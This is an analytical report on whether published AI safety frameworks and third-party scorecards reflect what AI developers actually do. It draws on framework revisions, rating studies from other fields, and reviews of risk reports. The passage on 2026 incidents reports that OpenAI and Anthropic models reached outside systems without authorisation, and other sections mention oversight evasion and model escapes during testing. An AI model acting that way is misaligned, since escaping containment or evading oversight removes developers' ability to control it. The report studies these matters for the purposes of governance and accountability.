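Among the marks that noticeably affect the ranking, those for audits and halting conditions are therefore the most open to empty compliance. In both cases the company chooses the standard it promises to meet, and SaferAI's graders give substantial credit for the promise even when the standard is lax or covers only procedure.

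## Do companies rewrite their frameworks to please the graders?

SaferAI gives some weak provisions good marks, but that doesn't show that companies wrote them to get those marks. If companies do write for the graders, we would expect a company to respond to a rating by adding clauses on the criteria where it scored badly, especially heavily weighted ones that are easy to address in writing, while its practice stays the same. We would also expect it to avoid edits that lose marks without reducing its burden.

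Nobody can test this prediction against a control group, because SaferAI graded every company that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments. The evidence comes from a handful of revisions, and it depends on whether the ratings explain their timing and content better than other causes do.

### Revisions that lost marks

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. In July, SaferAI gave the company 18%, and the Future of Life Institute advised it to bring the draft up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. xAI issued its final version on 20 August, about a month later. Google DeepMind scored 20% in July and replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new wording and listed the criteria on which each company lost marks.

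| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Where it lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams will test its safeguards | Outside red teams may receive unredacted documents | Outside checks of safeguards, external audit |
| xAI | It "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat | It "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted | Escalation, information sharing |
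| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A model doubles the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, for example | A model substantially speeds up research from "historical rates" | Danger thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
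| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

xAI loosened all four of its steps for responding to an imminent catastrophe. In February, it wrote that it "would" cut off the users involved, shut down a dangerous system and carry out a post-mortem, as well as notify the police. In August, it wrote that it "may" do each of these things.

SaferAI's list omits another change that seems at least as important. In the draft, xAI called safeguards "adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". In the final version, xAI wrote only that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on how a model performs on relevant benchmarks". xAI thus replaced a condition for release with its own case-by-case judgment.

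xAI also dropped most of its numbers. The draft gave example thresholds for eleven measures, such as solving no more than 30% of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench. In August, xAI made one of the eleven binding, the 50% limit on dishonesty, and added its limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions. The other ten figures disappeared. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI had offered those figures only as examples for future models, so Grok 4 didn't break a promise. But if xAI had made them binding, its newest model would have failed its own policy. That would be a stronger reason to delete a threshold than a few lost marks would be to keep it.

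These revisions are evidence against the charge, but they were less one-sided than SaferAI's list makes them look, because Stelling and colleagues were looking for weakened commitments and didn't list improvements. For example, xAI's August text added a description of the steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI now ranks xAI second of twelve on risk modelling. xAI's total score fell only from 18% to 16%, and Google DeepMind's stayed at 20%.

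Google DeepMind's unchanged total suggests that it gained marks elsewhere, or that its losses were too small to change the score. It may have gained marks for a new threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. SaferAI's criterion for known risks calls for this, and Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four of SaferAI's suggested risk areas. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it said the update drew on work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice.

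Loosening a clause may also do very little harm to a company's standing. Google DeepMind lost marks for weakening its promise to monitor safeguards but still has the highest mark on that criterion. A drafter who knew this would have little reason to object if a lawyer wanted to change "will" to "may".

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic ranked first with both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, so it had the most to lose in the rankings. In February 2026, it nevertheless removed a description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

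SaferAI had cited that sentence when it gave Anthropic 50% for "tone from the top". It had also given the company 50% for its commitment to pause, which contributed about 1.6 points to Anthropic's total under SaferAI's weights. If Anthropic had lost all of those points and nothing else had changed, it would have ranked below OpenAI in the March table.

Anthropic also weakened other parts of its framework that SaferAI grades. According to GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, protection against the theft of model weights by state-level attackers is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to argue, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels (an "affirmative case"). It kept the safeguards already in place, but now specifies future ones only one capability level ahead, down from two.

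Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because the available tests couldn't show whether models that came close to a threshold had crossed it. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

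Anthropic adds that it could have solved the problem by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That option would have appealed to a company writing to please SaferAI's graders. They can't test whether safeguards are adequate, so Anthropic could probably have kept most of its marks for pausing while making a pause very unlikely.

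This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and the revision also made it easier for the company to keep releasing models. The promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They would rather Anthropic state its limits honestly than make a commitment it wouldn't follow. So SaferAI had been giving Anthropic marks for a clause of doubtful value, as the charge predicts, but Anthropic gave up those marks by deleting the clause.

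Version 3.0 also contains new material that graders might like. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the goals nonbinding and will grade its own progress on them. The Future of Life Institute's panel later criticized Anthropic for weakening its pause commitment but still gave its framework the highest grade. The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments, so the change did little to hurt Anthropic's standing relative to its closest rivals.

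### Signs that companies do respond

Meta's rise in the Future of Life Institute's index looks like the best evidence on the other side. In the December 2025 edition, the institute ranked Meta sixth of eight companies and noted that Meta's new safety framework might lead to better disclosures. By summer 2026, Meta was fourth of nine, and the institute credited it with a framework with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats.

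| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Meta was the only company whose score rose, but its rank is a poor guide to how much it improved. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December. By summer, xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 0.9, so Meta would have moved up to fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member had joined the panel, so changes in the grading may explain part of the general fall in scores.

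The new framework probably doesn't account for all of Meta's 0.22-point gain either. Frameworks make up a sixth of the overall score, so Meta's grade in that domain would have had to rise by about 1.3 points, more than a full letter, to produce the whole gain. The panel also noticed that Meta had run more internal and external tests of its models, which is a change in practice. It found weaknesses in the new text that a company aiming for a high grade might have fixed, such as undisclosed thresholds and the board's lack of power over deployment.

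Answering the institute's survey is one of the easiest ways to gain credit in the index. Five companies replied for each of the last two editions, so participation shows no clear upward trend. xAI answered for both 2025 editions but not in 2026, so at least one other company must have started answering. The five that answered in 2026 also have the five highest overall scores. Their answers may have raised their grades, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to describe them.

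OpenAI is an earlier example. It moved ahead between the first two editions of the index partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and sharing information for the index, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. Sharing the information was clearly a response to the grader. Publishing the policy may have been one too, but the institute doesn't claim that OpenAI did it for the index.

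No company seems to have said publicly that it changed its framework because of a rating. G42 did take advice from SaferAI, one of the graders, while writing its framework, but that shows a grader influencing a framework by helping to draft it, not by scoring it.

### Writing for the law

Companies have also been rewriting their frameworks because the law now requires them to have one. xAI (2025) dated its next revision 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and said in the opening paragraphs that it complied with the law. Most of the new clauses cover topics that SB 53 requires a framework to address.

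| What xAI added | Topic in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| References to American, international and industry standards, with yearly reviews | Use of standards and best practices |
| Encryption of model weights, access controls and monitoring of transfers | Security of unreleased model weights |
| A review of test results and safeguards before deployment | Use of assessments in deployment decisions |
| A review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use |
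| Periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk | Internal governance |
| Monitoring for critical incidents | Response to critical safety incidents |

xAI did not restore the commitments that had cost it marks in August. It still writes that it "may" notify law enforcement, and outside red teams still have no firm role in testing its safeguards. The loss-of-control threshold is still a dishonesty rate below one in two. The new audits aren't independent, since the people who carry them out are responsible for managing the risks. If SaferAI's checklist had guided the revision, xAI would presumably have started with these weaknesses.

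The law may still have raised xAI's score by accident. In December, xAI replaced its own definition of catastrophic misuse with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and includes a model that evades its developer's control. xAI's mark for risk tolerance had been lower because its framework set no tolerance for loss of control. Someone who saw only a higher score could think xAI made the change in response to SaferAI rather than to California's law.

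The same difficulty applies to Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU published the code in July 2025, two months before version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria resemble parts of the code, so a company that follows it will often satisfy SaferAI too.

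METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text that any developer may copy. The November edition marks which passages derive from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, so the law's influence is easy to see. METR warns that it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't necessarily recommend the same text without the legal requirements.

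Some of METR's example clauses would probably score well with SaferAI. One promises a full risk assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and another promises lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles. SaferAI gave Naver 90% for a similar schedule. A company could copy METR's schedule to satisfy the EU's AI Office and gain marks without thinking about the scorecard. The criticism of scorecards therefore also applies to disclosure laws, which can reward a company for having a clause on every required topic.

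Anthropic comes closest to separating the influence of legal duties from that of grades, because it keeps two documents. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Two months later it loosened the voluntary policy that graders had been scoring, removing its best-known commitment despite the prospect of lower grades. This is only one company's decision, but the order of events suggests that legal duties influenced what Anthropic wrote more than scores did.

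Companies also copy one another. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, before SaferAI had rated anyone. But Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments without matching Anthropic's new reports.

### Ratings in other fields

The closest comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose. In October 2023, a Stanford-led group (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals where its training data came from. The average score was 37. For the second edition, in May 2024, the group asked developers to submit their own reports, and the fourteen that took part averaged 58. On average, each developer disclosed previously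 unpublished information on about 17 indicators.

So a rating can change what AI companies publish, at least when the graders ask for specific information and the companies agree to take part. In the 2025 edition, the industry average fell to about 40 across thirteen companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't measure only a change in behaviour.

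In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), researchers associated with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, objected that many of the index's indicators favored companies that sell access to a model over groups that give their models away and often can't know who uses them. They also worried that developers would pursue points instead of openness. Writing for the grader is a bigger problem with safety frameworks, because a company that promises an audit to gain a point still has to carry it out, while one that reveals its data sources to gain a point has already disclosed them.

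*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings improved their actual practices, later reducing their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The study compared newly rated and unrated companies among several hundred American firms, after KLD, which rated companies for socially minded investors, extended its environmental ratings to many more of them. The emissions data came from reports that companies had to file with the government. The effect of a poor rating was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where cheap improvements were available.

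By analogy, the AI developers with the lowest scores should improve most. Meta fits this pattern, but xAI doesn't. The result for regulated industries also suggests that ratings and law may reinforce each other, so SB 53 could make companies take their scores more seriously. However, KLD rated companies on their environmental record, so a polluter couldn't improve a poor rating much by rewriting its policy.

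Law schools responded in less useful ways. For *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) interviewed administrators and teachers about the U.S. News rankings, which relied on reputation surveys, students' test scores and grades, and graduates' employment, among other things. Some schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Others placed weaker students in part-time programmes, whose scores the magazine didn't count, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

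*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes both improvement and gaming in English health care. The government set targets, published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and could dismiss the managers of those that failed. Between 2002 and 2004, the reported share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23% to about 5%. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patients came in. About a third of ambulance services altered their records to show that they had reached urgent calls within the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

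The hospitals and law schools had strong reasons to want better ratings. Hospital managers could lose their jobs, and law schools could lose applicants to a rival ranked a few places higher. They could also influence those ratings, because they supplied much of the data and knew what the raters would count.

AI developers can raise their scores even more easily than law schools could, because they write the text that SaferAI grades, and SaferAI publishes its weights and suggests ways to score higher. But they seem to have much less reason to care about their scores than law schools did. There are no well-known cases of a developer losing a major customer, a licence or an executive because of a score. Developers also face several scorecards that disagree, rather than the one dominant ranking law schools faced, so a company with a bad grade can often point to a better one.

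The experience of English hospitals suggests that if a government required a minimum score from its suppliers, some companies would improve their safety work and others would improve only their paperwork. Investigators in England could uncover the altered response times by examining the ambulance services' records, but SaferAI's graders see no comparable records from AI developers.

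## Do written commitments predict what companies do?

Defenders of grading text assume that companies that promise more also do more. If that is true, grading the text is an easy and fair way to judge their practices. Otherwise, a high score misleads anyone who takes it as a sign of careful practice.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice "decoupling". A company might adopt a safety framework because governments and rivals expect one, while its engineers work as before. Practice can also be better than policy, when a careful company never writes down what it does.

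A score based on promises can still rank companies correctly despite such gaps. Suppose company A makes 40 promises and company B makes 20. If both keep half, A keeps 20 and B keeps 10, so the score ranks them correctly. If A keeps 20% and B keeps 80%, A keeps 8 and B keeps 16, so the score ranks them backwards. Decoupling makes such scores least reliable when the companies that promise most keep the smallest share of their promises.

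A good way to test whether written commitments predict what companies do is to compare companies that make a promise with companies that don't. This works better than counting broken promises, which would make the vaguest companies look the most reliable, because a company that writes that it "may" commission an audit can't break its word. If eight in ten companies that promise an audit have one, but so do seven in ten that promise nothing, an outsider learns very little from the promise. If only one in ten of the companies that promise nothing has an audit, the promise is a strong signal. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for safety frameworks, but a study of an earlier set of promises comes fairly close.

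### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

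| Commitment | Example of an indicator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Marks AI-generated images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports its safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advances AI safety research | 55% |
| Information sharing | Shares non-public information with government | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Has outsiders search for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
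| Society's greatest challenges | Supports training for students and workers | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Has a programme to detect insider threats | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen had signed essentially the same text, so signing could not have predicted these differences. The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies credit for signing, and these results are a reason not to. They are weaker evidence about safety frameworks, which differ between companies.

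Some of the averages can mislead. Half the companies got full marks for watermarking even though they don't make audio or image models. For the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score, which is 100% in their tables and 0% in their text. Model weight security has the lowest average either way, but a company with good security may not disclose its measures, to avoid helping attackers.

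A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, because the researchers used no journalism, leaks or outside analysis. Some points were easy to get. Every company earned one for joining an AI safety forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta earned one for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

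Companies could judge their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it had kept the promise on third-party reporting. The company didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, but they would probably do that anyway to sell the models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. A customer looking for a careful developer may not mind whether a promise changed the developer's conduct or merely described it, but the difference matters a great deal to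 a government that relies on promises to change conduct.

### Do the framework scores match?

Eight companies appear both in this study and in SaferAI's March 2026 table, which makes a rough comparison possible. Neither team has made it.

| Company | SaferAI, framework | Wang and colleagues, documented conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (SaferAI: Google DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
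| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.85, above the roughly 0.71 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with eight companies. This is the best available evidence that companies with better frameworks also do more, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests.

The evidence on conduct ends in December 2024, but SaferAI graded the 2025 versions of the frameworks, so the conduct came before the text that is supposed to predict it. Both scores also reward companies for publishing, and Wang's team counted safety frameworks among its documents. A large company with many policy staff would tend to do well on both, regardless of how carefully it handled its models.

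The correlation also depends on the companies at the two ends of the table. Among the four in the middle (Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon), it is roughly zero. SaferAI's scores may therefore help distinguish Anthropic from Cohere, which most people could do without them, but not Meta from Microsoft.

### The Seoul commitments and Grok 4

The easiest Seoul promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept this promise.

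In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed ten of the sixteen companies as having published something, including xAI's draft. METR's December inventory lists the same ten, so the other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) still seem to have published nothing. SaferAI's table leaves out these six, so any test of whether its scores predict conduct will exclude the companies that broke the most basic promise.

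A promise about a particular release is more revealing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. It had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results, and had committed at Seoul to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published no system card and would not say whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

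xAI did publish a model card later. It is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch and the same day as the final version of the framework. A grader who checked at the end of the year whether Grok 4 had a card would have found one. A business deciding in July whether to build a product on Grok 4 would have had nothing to read. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had also done the testing and broken only its promise to report it. Outsiders could see the missing report in July, but they couldn't check his claim about the tests.

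The episode is consistent with xAI's low score from SaferAI, which gave the company 18% that same month. But Nolan also notes that Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing their system cards, and OpenAI ranks second in SaferAI's table. A fair comparison would use the public dates to count the days between launch and report for every major release by every company.

### Incidents in 2026

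In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in SaferAI's table, both disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without authorisation. The incidents don't support the conclusion that the scores are worthless, or that disclosing such incidents is a sign of good governance.

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how capable a company's models are, how often the company tests them, how well it contains them, and whether it notices and discloses escapes. In an invented example, one company runs 1,000 tests with a 1% chance of an escape in each, and notices and discloses 80% of its escapes. Another runs 50 tests with a 4% chance in each, and discloses 25%.

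| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of an escape per test | 1% | 4% |
| Expected escapes | 10 | 2 |
| Share noticed and disclosed | 80% | 25% |
| Expected escapes the public hears of | 8 | 0.5 |

Company Y is four times as careless in each test, but the public would hear of sixteen times as many escapes from company X. With different numbers, the more careless company could also have the longer public record. Nobody can infer how careful a company is from its public record without knowing how often it tests and how many of its escapes it notices.

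A company could also follow its framework fully and still have a model escape during a test, if the framework deals mainly with releases and includes little about containment. The escape would then show a weakness in the framework rather than a gap between the framework and practice. To find decoupling, an investigator would have to identify a clause that covered the test and show that staff hadn't followed it.

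### Governance ratings and company results

Ratings of corporate governance allow a much better test, because thousands of companies have them and the bad outcomes are common enough to count. Commercial firms sell these ratings to investors as a guide to how well a company is run. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared four ratings of American companies from the end of 2005 with what happened to the companies afterwards. The outcomes included having to correct published earnings (419 companies, or about 6%) and facing class-action lawsuits from shareholders (191 companies, or about 3.5%).

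| Rating | Companies rated | Main basis | Did higher-rated companies correct their earnings less often? | Did they face fewer lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGQ | 5,059 | Boards, executive pay, takeover defences | No | No |
| GMI | 1,565 | Hundreds of factual questions about governance | Yes | Only after adjustment |
| TCL | 1,906 | Analysts' judgement | No | Only before adjustment |
| AGR | 6,714 | Mostly accounting data | Yes | Yes |

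The adjustment accounts for other differences between companies, such as their size and how their share prices behaved. CGQ, perhaps the best known of the four, had almost no predictive value. Before adjustment, companies with higher CGQ ratings faced more lawsuits.

Even a rating that is a statistically significant predictor may be of little practical use. Of 1,489 companies with GMI ratings and the other necessary data, 108 corrected their earnings. A statistical model without the rating flagged 98 companies as risky, and 11 of those had corrected their earnings. With the rating added, the model flagged 240 companies, including 28 that had corrected their earnings. The rating helped find 17 more problem companies, but the share of correct warnings barely rose, from 11.2% to 11.7%.

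AGR had the best record and was the least related to formal governance. More than 90 facts about boards, pay and similar matters explained 49% of the variation in CGQ but only 5% in AGR. This supports grading conduct rather than formal arrangements. However, AGR had an advantage in this test, because accounting data should be good at predicting accounting problems.

*Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), the published version, concludes that the ratings don't give shareholders useful information. In *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Gwynne quotes Gow advising companies to question whether it is worth trying to improve their ratings.

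We can't infer from these results how well SaferAI's scores predict conduct. They might predict better than the governance ratings did, because a clause on testing for biological weapons concerns the danger itself, while a rule on takeovers is only remotely connected to errors in a company's accounts. But SaferAI grades promises, while the governance raters mostly graded arrangements that companies really had, such as independent directors. The study is best read as a warning that experts can build a detailed rating, and investors can pay for it, even though nobody has shown that it predicts much.

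As a measure, earnings corrections also share a weakness with counts of AI incidents. As Daines and colleagues point out, a company can correct its earnings only if somebody discovers the mistake, so a correction is partly a sign that the company's controls work.

### Climate grades and emissions

The Transition Pathway Initiative, a project led by large investors, comes closest to comparing companies' policies with their results. It gives each company one grade for how it manages climate change and another for its emissions, past and planned. Researchers set the management grade, a level from 0 to 5, by answering up to 23 yes-or-no questions from public documents, such as whether the board is responsible for climate policy and whether executives' pay depends on it.

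In the *TPI State of Transition Report 2024*, Dietz, Amin and colleagues tested whether companies with better management grades later made larger cuts in emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output). The highest management grade at the time was Level 4.

| Year of the management grade | Companies | Cut by 2021, Level 4 | Cut by 2021, Levels 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 72 | 9.6% | About 3.6% |
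| 2018 | 151 | 3.8% | 4.7% |

The 2017 grades seemed to predict cuts, but the 2018 grades didn't, in a sample twice as large. Leaving out airlines, which the pandemic hit hardest, didn't change the 2018 result. A separate study of more than 2,000 companies by FTSE Russell, an index provider, found larger cuts at better-graded companies but reported no statistical tests. Dietz and colleagues conclude that there are signs of a positive relationship, but it isn't yet robust.

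The relationship between management grades and companies' targets was much clearer. At Level 5, which the researchers had since added, 74% of companies had emissions plans for 2050 in line with limiting warming to below 2°C, compared with 53% at Level 4 and a lower share at Levels 0 to 3. So the grades were more reliably associated with ambitious promises than with actual cuts. Part of the association with promises is built in, because a few of the 23 questions ask about targets.

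The same could happen with AI developers. Comparing SaferAI's scores with companies' other publications might show a strong correlation but reveal little about what the companies do. This objection applies, at least partly, to the 0.85 correlation with the White House study.

The initiative has since extended its management grades to more than 2,000 companies. Russell (2025), in *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, describes a disconnect between the targets companies set and the emissions cuts they report. Car makers and electricity companies had cut the most, probably because they can use proven low-carbon technology. By analogy, AI developers may be quicker to keep a promise to test their models, which they know how to do, than one to protect model weights against a hostile state.

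Companies can measure their emissions in tonnes, and many report them every year, so climate researchers have data that graders of AI developers lack. No such figure exists for the risk that a developer imposes on the public.

### What a real test would need

To test whether written commitments predict what AI developers do, researchers could record whether each company took specific actions, such as publishing a system card by launch day, running its tests on schedule or commissioning an outside audit. They would include actions that a company hadn't promised to take. They would grade the frameworks first and then follow the companies for a year or two.

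There are too few developers for a comparison of their total scores to show much, but researchers could compare promised and unpromised actions within each company. Suppose a company promised 10 of 20 possible actions, and later took 8 of those and 3 of the others. That difference couldn't be due to the company's size or general attitude to safety, because both would affect all 20 actions. The company might still have promised only what it was already doing, so researchers would want to know which actions were new. If the same pattern appeared at most companies, written commitments would be a useful guide to what companies do.

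To make this easier, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a commitment, explaining what they have done about it and whether they changed anything as a result. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such reports would still need checking, since Salesforce believed it had kept its promise.

Researchers would need a common definition of incidents that includes near misses. They would also need to know how many tests each company ran and how it discovered each problem. Having the same outside team test every company's models would help even more, because differences in what companies disclose would matter less.

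Some of this information is already public, and California's requirement for a report with each new model should add to it. To check promises about what happens inside a company, researchers would still need its internal records or accounts from people who were there.

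## Can outsiders grade implementation and decisions reliably?

Suppose a company promises that before it releases any new model, an outside team will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A grader can use four kinds of evidence to judge whether the testing happened and whether it did any good.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company promised, and whether it published a test report before the release | Whether the tests were any good, and what the company left out |
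| Company surveys | Practices that the company hasn't described elsewhere | Whether the answers are accurate and complete |
| Outside tests of released models | Whether the model still helps with biological weapons | Why the company released it, and what it does with models it keeps to itself |
| Audits with internal access | When the results arrived, who read them and how they affected the decision | Whatever the company kept from the auditors |

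Only an audit with internal access can establish much about the decision itself. Such audits hardly existed for AI developers until recently, but several outside groups have now read internal records and published their findings.

### Following the steps and reducing the risk

An audit compares what a company did with a fixed standard, such as its own framework. External reviewers usually start from an argument the company has written and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion. In either case, outsiders can check whether staff followed the required steps or judge whether those steps reduced the risk, but the second task is much harder.

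Compliance with a safety framework can be a poor measure of how well a developer manages risk, as Anthropic's October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows. Anthropic reported finishing its latest round of tests three days late. A compliance auditor would have to record a breach, but Anthropic explained that its teams had used the extra time to get better results from the tests. It also reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. That shortcoming matters more because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic considered the risk small in both cases.

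It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A round of tests two months late under the old rule would now be on time, so a compliance audit would give the company a better result for the same conduct.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

The Risk Reports and the self-graded roadmap in version 3 of Anthropic's policy give outsiders more to judge. In April 2026, the company announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. An auditor could confirm both quickly. But launching a project doesn't reduce risk until the project produces something, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

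Version 3.2, also from April, gave a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the reviewers and brief it regularly. Management therefore has less freedom to pick a friendly reviewer, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

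METR has reviewed parts of two Risk Reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

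Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant before reporting this result. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

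METR grades the strength of the reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low but found "significant issues" in the argument, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

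That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so a grader of decision quality should not credit Anthropic with it, even though the conclusion seems to have been right. Anthropic did have other evidence that it hadn't published, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR thought this made the case meaningfully stronger. A fair mark for the decision would therefore be higher than one for the report, but lower than METR's agreement suggests.

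Anthropic could have vetoed the review, because the arrangement was still a pilot. A company with a veto can allow favourable reviews to be published and block the rest. Here METR was free to disclose that a review was under way, so readers would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to have only a right to redact. The model came out in February and METR published its review in May, which was poor timing for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

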